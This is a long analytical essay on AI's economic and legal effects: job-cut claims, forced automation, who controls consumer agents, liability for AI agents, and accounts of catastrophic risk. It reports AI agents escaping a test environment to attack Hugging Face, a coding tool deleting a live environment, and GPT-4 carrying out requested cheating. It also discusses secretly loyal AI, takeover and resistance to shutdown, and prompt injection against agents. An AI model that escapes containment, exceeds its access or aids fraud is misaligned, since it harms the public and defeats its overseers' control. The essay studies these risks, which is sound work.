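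The count tracks announced job cuts, and a few large announcements can dominate it, so a sixteenfold rise in a month doesn't mean AI became sixteen times better at replacing people. In November Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Many of the jobs in such a plan won't be cut for years, and the company could still change it. Blumenfeld reports that total announced cuts for the year were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025.

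Employers have reasons to blame AI for job cuts even when it isn't the main cause, since investors may rather hear about efficiency than weak sales. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) calls the evidence for a link between AI and the cuts "patchy". Tangermann (2026), in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, reports that more than 90% of executives said AI had no impact on employment, and almost as many said it had none on productivity. The survey counts executives rather than jobs, so its results are compatible with large cuts at a few big firms. A company could make its claim easier to test by saying which work AI now does. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast recommend this, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

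Payroll records are better evidence because they don't depend on what employers say. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to other workers. They controlled for shocks to each firm, so a bad year at particular companies can't easily explain the gap. A Stanford study from August 2026 also found young workers in exposed occupations lagging behind, largely because of weaker hiring. The researchers described this as an early indicator, not an estimate of AI's effect, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

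Unemployment figures look less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't classed as unemployed. This is consistent with the payroll studies, because a graduate who would have become a junior programmer may be working in a shop instead. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring.

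AI has probably reduced openings in some occupations, though by much less than layoff announcements suggest. It is reasonable to say that AI "took" those jobs if that means they would exist without it. But employers still decide what to do with the labour that AI saves. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance let customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. A company with 100 such workers could resolve 15% more problems, or the same number with 87 people. That choice depends on demand and on what managers want, not on the software. If managers choose the smaller staff, they can leave posts empty instead of announcing cuts.

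Call centres show how much the result can vary. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the industry's global headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight straight quarters of year-on-year decline. In middle-income countries, call centres grew along with other office work until the launch of ChatGPT, then stalled or declined while the other work kept growing, so a general slump in office work is an unlikely explanation. Yet in the Philippines, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million.

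The two figures may differ partly because they cover different periods and use different definitions. Revelio Labs has data for 2026 and found the steepest fall in the latest quarter. But Philippine employment can also grow while the global total shrinks. The decline began in rich countries, and a company there might close its own call centre, give some of the work to a chatbot and send the rest to Manila. AI could even encourage this by making workers in Manila more productive. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Torsten Slok as saying that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. But as The Straits Times points out, a growing total doesn't rule out displacement by AI, because hiring might have been stronger without it. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also reduce Philippine jobs for reasons unrelated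 to AI.

### Whether competition leaves firms a choice

A firm may reply that it has no real choice, because it will lose business if its rivals automate and it doesn't. When the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, competition leads firms to automate more than is good for them, even though they all foresee the harm. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. But the worker then has less to spend, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

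In their illustrative case, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace 30% of their income. Suppose the wage is $100 per task and there are ten firms. Automating a task saves a firm $70. The industry loses 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 in sales, but the firm that automated loses only a tenth of that, $3.50. Suppose also that integrating each further task costs an extra $1 for every percentage point of work already automated. Each firm keeps automating until this cost reaches $66.50, when AI does 66.5% of its work. All ten would make more profit if they all stopped at 35%, but no firm gains by stopping alone, whatever the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole $35 loss.

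Competition also discourages review. In the insurance example, a firm that bears half the losses pays $12 per claim with review ($10 for the review and $2 for the errors that get through) and $10 without it. A firm that reviews claims therefore has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't.

In the model, firms are identical and depend on the spending of the workers they dismiss. Real firms differ, and one with large profits or loyal customers can afford to keep people that a struggling rival can't. An industry that sells mostly abroad would also lose few sales from its own layoffs. The employment figures for 2026 show nothing close to automation on this scale.

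If competition really does force a firm to automate, other people may still have a choice. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a voluntary agreement among the firms would fail, because each would profit by breaking it. They recommend a tax on automation equal to the loss each firm imposes on the others, which is $31.50 per task in this example. The tax would bring automation back down to 35%. Competitive pressure therefore moves part of the decision from managers to the governments that set the rules of competition, not to the AI.

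### Who controls a consumer's AI agent?

A firm that deploys an AI agent usually chooses its tools and permissions, while a consumer usually gets an agent that a company built and runs. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) ask whether these consumer agents will serve their users, and look for clues in older software that promised to do so, including ad blockers and spam filters.

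Google's Chrome browser used to let ad blockers inspect and cancel any request that a web page made. In 2019 Google announced a redesign under which an ad blocker must submit a limited set of rules in advance for the browser to apply. Google cited security and speed, and the old arrangement did give malicious extensions broad powers. But Google also sells advertising, and the redesign weakened ad blockers without banning them, though developers disagree about how much. The Firefox browser kept the old arrangement, so users who want full blocking can switch.

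Volunteers and small organisations once kept the blocklists used to filter spam and argued about them in public. As spammers became more sophisticated, the large email providers moved filtering into private systems that used data only they had. Inboxes became much cleaner, but users and other outsiders could no longer effectively challenge the filtering criteria.

Gamba and colleagues think something similar may be happening with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and most of its major competitors adopted it within a year. The standard is now looked after by the Agentic AI Foundation, whose governing board consists of companies such as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Users' organisations have no formal standing. Anyone can propose a change to the standard, but Gamba and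 colleagues argue that paying members hold the real power. Their evidence shows that the board controls the budget, investments and membership rules, but not that it decides what goes into the standard.

The companies that host AI agents have more direct control. Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to find the cheapest good kettle, and its provider lets it connect to only four shops. Even if the agent compares their kettles perfectly and follows her instructions exactly, she won't hear about a better one in a fifth shop. Training the agent to serve her more faithfully wouldn't help, because the provider fixed the options before she asked. If millions of people use the same agent, the excluded shops may lose sales however good their kettles are. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could then stop reflecting what people want, because shared biases don't cancel out as independent mistakes do.

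Providers can have good reasons for such limits, since a fifth shop might be fraudulent or try to plant instructions in the AI agent's prompt. Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that giving users more control isn't always good, because some would use it to harm others. They want outsiders to be able to inspect what AI agents do, and users to have formal grounds for challenging a default that works against them, as investors have with financial advisers. For now, the standard's open licence lets anyone with the technical skill run their own AI agent and choose which services to connect, but most people use hosted agents.

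## Who answers for what an AI agent does?

Several companies usually help build and run a hosted AI agent, so it can be hard to say who should answer for the harm it does. Suppose an agent pays a fraudster from its user's bank account. The user gave a careless instruction, the host left out a check on new payees, and the developer trained a model that acts on false claims in the text it reads. Each can blame the other two. Some writers fear that nobody will deserve the blame in such cases, while others fear that it will fall on whoever was closest to the incident.

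### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. For example, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

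Matthias argues that machines that learn during use disrupt this arrangement. In one of his examples, an office tower's lift adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory. In such cases, Matthias writes, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Most current language models don't keep learning after release, but AI agents raise much the same problem because an agent's plan doesn't exist until the agent runs.

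The argument holds people responsible only if they controlled the particular event, which is a stricter test than we usually apply. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible for taking the risk. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls that a different point, but it is often the one that matters to a victim. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than he suggests, and exists only when everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. Even then, the victim may get compensation. Matthias mentions a NASA technician whose remote-controlled rover falls into a hole during a Martian sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and the public bears the loss, much as taxes and insurance spread the cost of other accidents.

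*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes nearly the opposite failure, arguing that people may wrongly hold someone responsible who had limited control over what an automated system did. Elish studied several well-known accidents involving such systems and the press coverage of them. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, as explained by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

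A remedy for one of these problems can cause the other. Putting a human in the loop is the obvious way to ensure that someone answers for a machine's errors. Matthias considers this for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the program exists because there is no expert. A clinic could still have a nurse sign every result. If the program then diagnosed cancer in a healthy patient, the nurse would be responsible on paper, though she had no means of catching the error.

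Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on what she could have done. A bank employee has real control over a large transfer if she has an hour to examine it, the relevant documents and the power to refuse it. An employee who approves three hundred transfers an hour has the same formal authority, but if she misses a fraud, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that pace.

### How people assign cause and blame

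María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado ran the five experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* to see how ordinary people judge such cases. British and American participants, recruited online, read a short story in which a person and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each one's causal role and blame from 0 to 100. The stories differed in who set the goal and who chose the means. In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking.

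| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User tells the AI to make money; the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells a person to make money by hacking accounts | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells a person to make money; the person decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

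The first three rows come from an experiment with 159 recruits, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 162. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as more of a cause than the AI, by 0.52 standard deviations. When the AI chose the hacking, they rated the AI higher, by 0.69 standard deviations. Their ratings of the AI did not change significantly when it also chose the goal. So these participants gave little weight to the tool theorists' point that people set the goals, and cared mainly about who had decided to break the law.

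But participants judged people and machines differently. A person who hacked accounts on an AI's orders got a causal rating of 84, while an AI that did so on a person's orders got 62. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the person as freer to refuse.

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer about as causal as the user who ordered the hacking or the AI that chose it. So these participants still held a human responsible when the AI had chosen the crime. But the developer was at fault in both versions, so the experiment doesn't cover the case that troubled Matthias, in which everyone was careful.

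Participants gave the user lower ratings when the story had more parts. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI chose the hacking, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, although the user had done the same thing. The two ratings came from separate experiments, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the participants. Still, a defendant might benefit from describing an accident as the work of a long chain of components.

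All five experiments used variations on one crime, and none included a reviewer who had approved the transfers. They therefore don't show whether people would make such a reviewer into a moral crumple zone.

### Delegation as cover for cheating

If people blame a user less when the AI picks the means, a dishonest user has a reason to let the AI pick them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how people behave when they can delegate this way. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true total was 35, so someone who reported ten sixes would gain an extra 25 cents. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a machine.

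| How the participant reported | What the participant had to specify | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personally | Each number | 95% |
| Machine following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine learning from examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | About 50% |
| Machine pursuing a goal | A setting on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

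A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found nearly the same rates among those who did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would if they wrote a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6".

Random choice may explain part of the last two rates, but it can't explain the whole result. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to what the researchers found. With the three sets of examples, the figure would be 33%. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half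 of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. Had they chosen at random among the six dishonest settings, only a sixth would have done so. The main findings also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers.

It isn't clear that the machine itself made people less honest. In a later study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent, and they didn't ask the AI for significantly more cheating. In a game about declaring income for tax, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of it and people 85.0%. The vagueness of the order probably mattered more than who received it. Köbis and colleagues didn't give anyone a dial for directing a human assistant, so people might cheat just as much through an employee with a vague target.

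An employee, however, may refuse to cheat. When participants asked for full cheating on the die rolls, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human agents refused even though the researchers paid them extra to comply. The models tested were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. The findings about how people delegate don't depend on the model, because the machines in the first two studies were simple programs that followed their settings.

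Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that if someone wants a dishonest result, giving a vague order is easier on their conscience and leads observers to blame them less. However, Carro and Lagnado described the user's request as innocent, and observers might judge more harshly if they knew the vagueness was deliberate.

### A chatbot's promise

Courts have had little difficulty deciding who is responsible when a company's own system gives a customer wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and then asked for a refund, which the airline refused.

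In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Rivers (2024) found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that this in effect suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just a part of the airline's website.

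The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline never explained, though later accounts often attribute the wording to the airline. The case was easy because the chatbot spoke for the company to its own customer, on a subject where the company knew the right answer. The chatbot didn't take any action, and nobody disputed that the airline had chosen to deploy it. The decision therefore offers little guidance on how to divide a loss between the developer of an AI agent and the firm that deployed it.

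### What California's AB 316 forbids

California has since barred the argument that Rivers thought he had heard. In civil suits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system from asserting that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

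The law was mostly a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports no known case of a defendant using the defence successfully, and gives Air Canada as its only example of an attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the Senate clarified that defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or whether they could have foreseen the harm, and can still argue that someone else was partly at fault.

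Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills, and the agent sends $40,000 meant for a supplier to a scammer. If the supplier sues, the firm can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. It can argue that no reasonable firm would have anticipated the scam, or that the supplier let the scammer into its email account. In an ordinary negligence claim, the supplier must still prove that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to meet that duty, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

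The law therefore stops companies from defending themselves by blaming the AI, but it doesn't close Matthias's gap. A negligence claim can still fail if the harm was unforeseeable and everyone took reasonable care. A company may also try to reintroduce the barred argument as evidence that nobody could have predicted the agent's behaviour. Judges will have to decide when such evidence is about foreseeability and when it only repeats the barred defence.

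Legislators could close the gap with strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for certain harms even without fault. This would give developers a reason to prevent accidents that a court might not call negligent, but it would also make careful companies pay for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented, and might keep useful products off the market. AB 316 doesn't impose strict liability, but some plaintiffs are trying to use it anyway. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida is claiming strict liability, negligence and public nuisance in a suit over harm that it attributes to ChatGPT. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) notes that a proposed European AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn.

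### California's case against OpenAI

No person at OpenAI ordered the attack on Hugging Face, which makes it harder for courts to assign responsibility than in a case about a wrong answer on fares. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

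Attorney General Rob Bonta contends that these practices make OpenAI a public nuisance, a danger to the public at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Under this claim, the state has to prove that the company's way of testing its models endangered the public, but not that a person directed the attack. The agents' independence may even help the state's case, because a system that acts without instructions needs stronger containment.

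OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. As of early December, no steps in the case had been reported after the complaint, and no court had ruled on its allegations.

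Pusateri's reply could help OpenAI, which can argue that it took as much care as others in its industry if every major lab has the same problem. But the reply could also hurt OpenAI, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab has identified it.

OpenAI's responsibility will depend largely on how precisely it had to foresee the harm. It could have expected its agents to break out of the test somehow, but hardly to attack Hugging Face in particular. But a dog owner who expected a bite on the hand is still responsible if the dog bites someone's leg.

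The state also reports that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number supports the claim of a continuing danger, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July, unless the state can show how many of the incidents happened before then.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued, although it has no mind of its own. Some people propose a similar legal status for AI systems. A victim who couldn't work out whether the user, host or developer was at fault could then sue the AI agent, and businesses would know who was bound by a contract the agent had made. Hadfield and Koh observe that suing an agent for damages works only if it has assets that a court can seize.

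Opponents of legal personhood for AI agents fear that the people behind an agent would use its status to escape responsibility. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against ideas that might let those who profited from AI "ultimately avoid liability for the consequences of their creation". In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned that granting AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

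If an AI agent were a legal person, the firm that set it up might avoid paying for the damage it does, just as a company's owners usually don't have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a firm gives such an agent $50,000 and lets it trade. If the agent does $2 million of damage and the same rule applies, its victims will recover at most $50,000, while the firm keeps any profit it has already withdrawn.

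Legislators could avoid this by making the AI agent liable in addition to the people behind it, but then personhood would add little for the victim. A law could instead require anyone who launches such an agent to register it and insure it for $2 million, which would give the victim someone to sue and money to collect. Personhood seems most useful when nobody can find the owner, for example if an anonymous person leaves an agent running on rented servers. Even then, the agent could pay only if its owner had set money aside, and an owner who hid from the courts would probably have ignored any rule requiring that.

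Some people favour personhood for the sake of the AI systems rather than their victims. That argument depends on whether the systems have interests of their own, and giving them rights for that reason wouldn't require releasing anyone else from liability.

### Do companies gain by calling their AI autonomous?

Medsker and Virmani think the word "autonomous" helps companies, much as Rehak thinks "agency" does. Engineers who call a system autonomous mean only that it works without constant prompting, but philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant mean that a being governs itself by moral principles, which no current AI system can do. Medsker and Virmani argue that if a company attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous behavior", it seems to have explained the failure without naming anyone responsible.

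The word can have this effect, but companies haven't always wanted it to. Air Canada seemed to blame its chatbot and lost. When Amazon's coding tool reportedly deleted a live environment, Amazon blamed misconfigured access rather than the AI. Amazon sells that tool, so it had a commercial reason to defend it, even if that meant blaming its own engineers. An airline that only uses a chatbot has less reason to protect the chatbot's reputation. Blaming the engineers resembles Elish's crumple zone, although they did control the access settings, so the criticism may have been fair.

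Calling a system autonomous can also hurt the company in court. If a developer testifies that nobody can predict how its agent will act, that supports a defense that it couldn't have foreseen a particular accident. But the developer has also, in effect, admitted to releasing something it couldn't predict. Someone who goes ahead despite knowing of a serious risk is reckless, which is usually worse than being careless. The California Attorney General already makes this kind of argument, alleging that OpenAI was "well aware" that its models don't behave predictably.

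Unpredictability is therefore a stronger defense for some defendants than for others. A small firm that bought an AI agent after the vendor assured it that the agent was reliable can plausibly say it had no warning. The developer ran the tests and saw the failures, so it can much less plausibly plead ignorance. Carro and Lagnado found the same difference in their experiments. When the AI rather than the user chose to hack, participants blamed the user much less but judged the developer about the same.

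Responsibility also depends on what a developer told its customers before an accident. If it clearly warned them that an agent might misuse access to their accounts, they could decide whether to take the risk, and those who ignored the warning would bear more of the responsibility. A developer that advertised a dependable assistant and called it unpredictable only after the damage would have a weaker defence, and might have to answer for the advertisement too. But a clear warning makes it harder to sell an agent for unsupervised work.

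## Does catastrophic risk come from AI systems or from the people who direct them?

Courts can make a company pay for the damage its AI agent does, but only if the company can afford it and the courts still work. Writers on catastrophic risk are concerned with harm that nobody could put right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent disempowerment. In the last case, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no real influence over the long-term future and no realistic way of regaining it.

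Popular stories about AI catastrophe usually begin with a machine that turns on its makers. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls this the "Skynet fallacy", after the hostile computer in the Terminator films. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI companies, complains that such stories don't suggest realistic policy changes. Sienicki and Sienicki take the possibility of disaster seriously, but they also think hostility is the wrong thing to look for, because a badly specified goal, a harmful user or a reckless organisation can cause a disaster through a machine that isn't hostile. The four usual accounts of how a disaster could happen differ greatly in how much they depend on the machine's own agency.

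### Four accounts of catastrophe

In cases of misuse, people supply the aim. A model needs the relevant knowledge to help a terrorist make a weapon, but it doesn't need goals of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as its developer intended, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. The system's competence still matters, because an AI agent that could carry out the difficult steps itself would let less skilled people try.

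In the second account, concentration of power, a few people use obedient AI to take or keep control of a state. Humans supply the aim here too, but the AI systems have to do work that once needed thousands of officials and soldiers.

In a misaligned takeover, an AI system pursues ends that its developers and principals did not intend, and prevents them from stopping it. Whatever its goal, a system may do better with more money and computers, and will probably fail if someone switches it off, so a good enough planner might seek resources and resist shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that not every capable system must behave this way. They say a system would also need autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence, along with weak safeguards around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did seek access that nobody had given them, but apparently to pass a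 test, not to gain lasting control.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions. This could happen as firms and governments pursue their own aims, even if none of them intends it.

| Question | Misuse | Concentration of power | Misaligned takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The attacker | A leader or small group | The AI system, against its developer's intentions | Many firms and governments, none of which aims at the outcome |
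| Who chooses the means? | The attacker, the AI or both | Largely the AI, under orders | The AI system | Each organisation, increasingly on AI advice |
| Who grants the power to act? | Whoever gives the attacker access | The institutions that replace their staff with AI | Deployers at first; the system acquires the rest | Everyone who replaces people with AI |
| Who could stop it? | Developers, police and other defenders | Officials, courts and rivals who still have power of their own | Developers and deployers, if they notice in time | Governments and citizens, if they act together |
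| Who answers for it? | The attacker, and perhaps the developer | The leader, if anyone can still enforce the law | The developer and deployer | Nobody in particular |

Only a takeover needs a system with ends that no person gave it. None of the four needs a conscious machine.

### How obedient AI could help a few people seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. In October 1973, for example, President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal.

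A leader who could replace soldiers with AI would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is arming. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if the two conflict. This makes no difference in ordinary times, but in a constitutional crisis the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

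An AI system might also serve someone secretly. The head of an AI company could tell the company's internal AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors, until an army buys one of them without knowing about its secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that this would be very difficult because it would take a lot of technical work that other employees would notice. It gets easier as AI takes over more of AI research, which is already happening at OpenAI.

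Their third concern is that a few people could have far better AI than everyone else. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per second. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-equivalent workers. This range is wide and depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, but even a million tireless planners and hackers would greatly help one person.

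This account needs AI systems that can plan and act for long periods without supervision. They don't need aims of their own, and having none would suit the plotters better. A system that does only what its user wants would be dangerous in a coup, although people who call AI a tool usually mean to reassure. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which would give the systems part of the role that reluctant officers have played. But people write the rules for refusal, and a leader may be able to have them rewritten. So Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards.

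Buying from several suppliers may be difficult. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs. A flaw in one company's models could affect a large share of their customers at once.

Existing systems offer some evidence about how AI serves those in power, though none of it concerns a coup. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems used in countries ranging from the United States to China, and finds features that enable authoritarian rule in systems from both democracies and autocracies. Security and military institutions often run centralised systems without formal oversight. More fragmented systems spread responsibility among so many organisations that nobody is clearly accountable. The paper attributes the results in these cases to choices by developers,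 administrators and users, though six systems can't show how common the problem is.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), the best-known statement of the gradual account, starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and both do badly if too many of these people stop cooperating. Voting and the law also make institutions serve people, but they are easier to defend when those in power need the public's help.

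Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work and spending. A mass strike that halves this income costs it 40% of its revenue, so it has to take the strikers seriously. Now suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most jobs. Companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that don't, and the government automates its own offices to save money. Eventually 90% of its revenue comes from taxes on AI companies. A strike that halves the remaining 10% would cost the government only 5% of its revenue. People would still have the right to strike, but the government would have much less reason to respond to their demands.

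Changes in one part of society then make resistance harder in others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organise. If machines do the work, more harmful cultures may also succeed, because a way of life that leaves its followers unable to work would no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the worst case, people can't reverse the process, and they could die out if nobody in power has a reason to leave them the land, energy and food they need.

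In this scenario, no AI system has to want anything, and each one could do exactly what the company or ministry that runs it asks. However, AI would have to replace people in nearly all the roles that give them leverage. If it mostly makes workers more productive, employers and governments will still need them. The employment figures for 2026 suggest some lost openings for young workers, which is far less replacement than this scenario would require.

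People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete at first with teams of people and AI assistants rather than with AI agents alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well, a growing share of important work will follow what people care about less closely. The analysts in the farming trial, who mostly adopted the choices an AI agent suggested, would still count as human workers in employment statistics.

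Oil states may show what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' money. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a society run on AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments get most of their income from oil. The paper says most citizens of such countries live in abject poverty, but this is untrue of Saudi Arabia, where the state has spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. Oil money seems to let rulers ignore their citizens, but whether they do depends a lot on which institutions exist when the money arrives.

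The paper recommends taxing AI use early, before governments lose their reason to look after people. The tax could support those who lose their jobs. But by the paper's own reasoning, a government funded by AI taxes needs its citizens less, so the tax would not restore citizens' bargaining power unless it came with stronger political rights.

### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

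*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that, unless AI is misaligned, gradual disempowerment becomes concentration of power among people, because someone still owns the obedient AI that does all the work. If human labour earns nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. It is also hard to see how a few dozen heads of government and company bosses would all let themselves lose control when each has truthful AI advisers warning them of what is coming.

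The essay guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It describes itself as rough notes after a couple of days' thought, so the number doesn't deserve much weight. It also tries to make the best case for the opposite view. If about twenty companies and several rival blocs compete, people may come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and anyone who insists on honest advice may fall behind. This seems possible, but it requires systems that mislead their users, which is at least mild misalignment.

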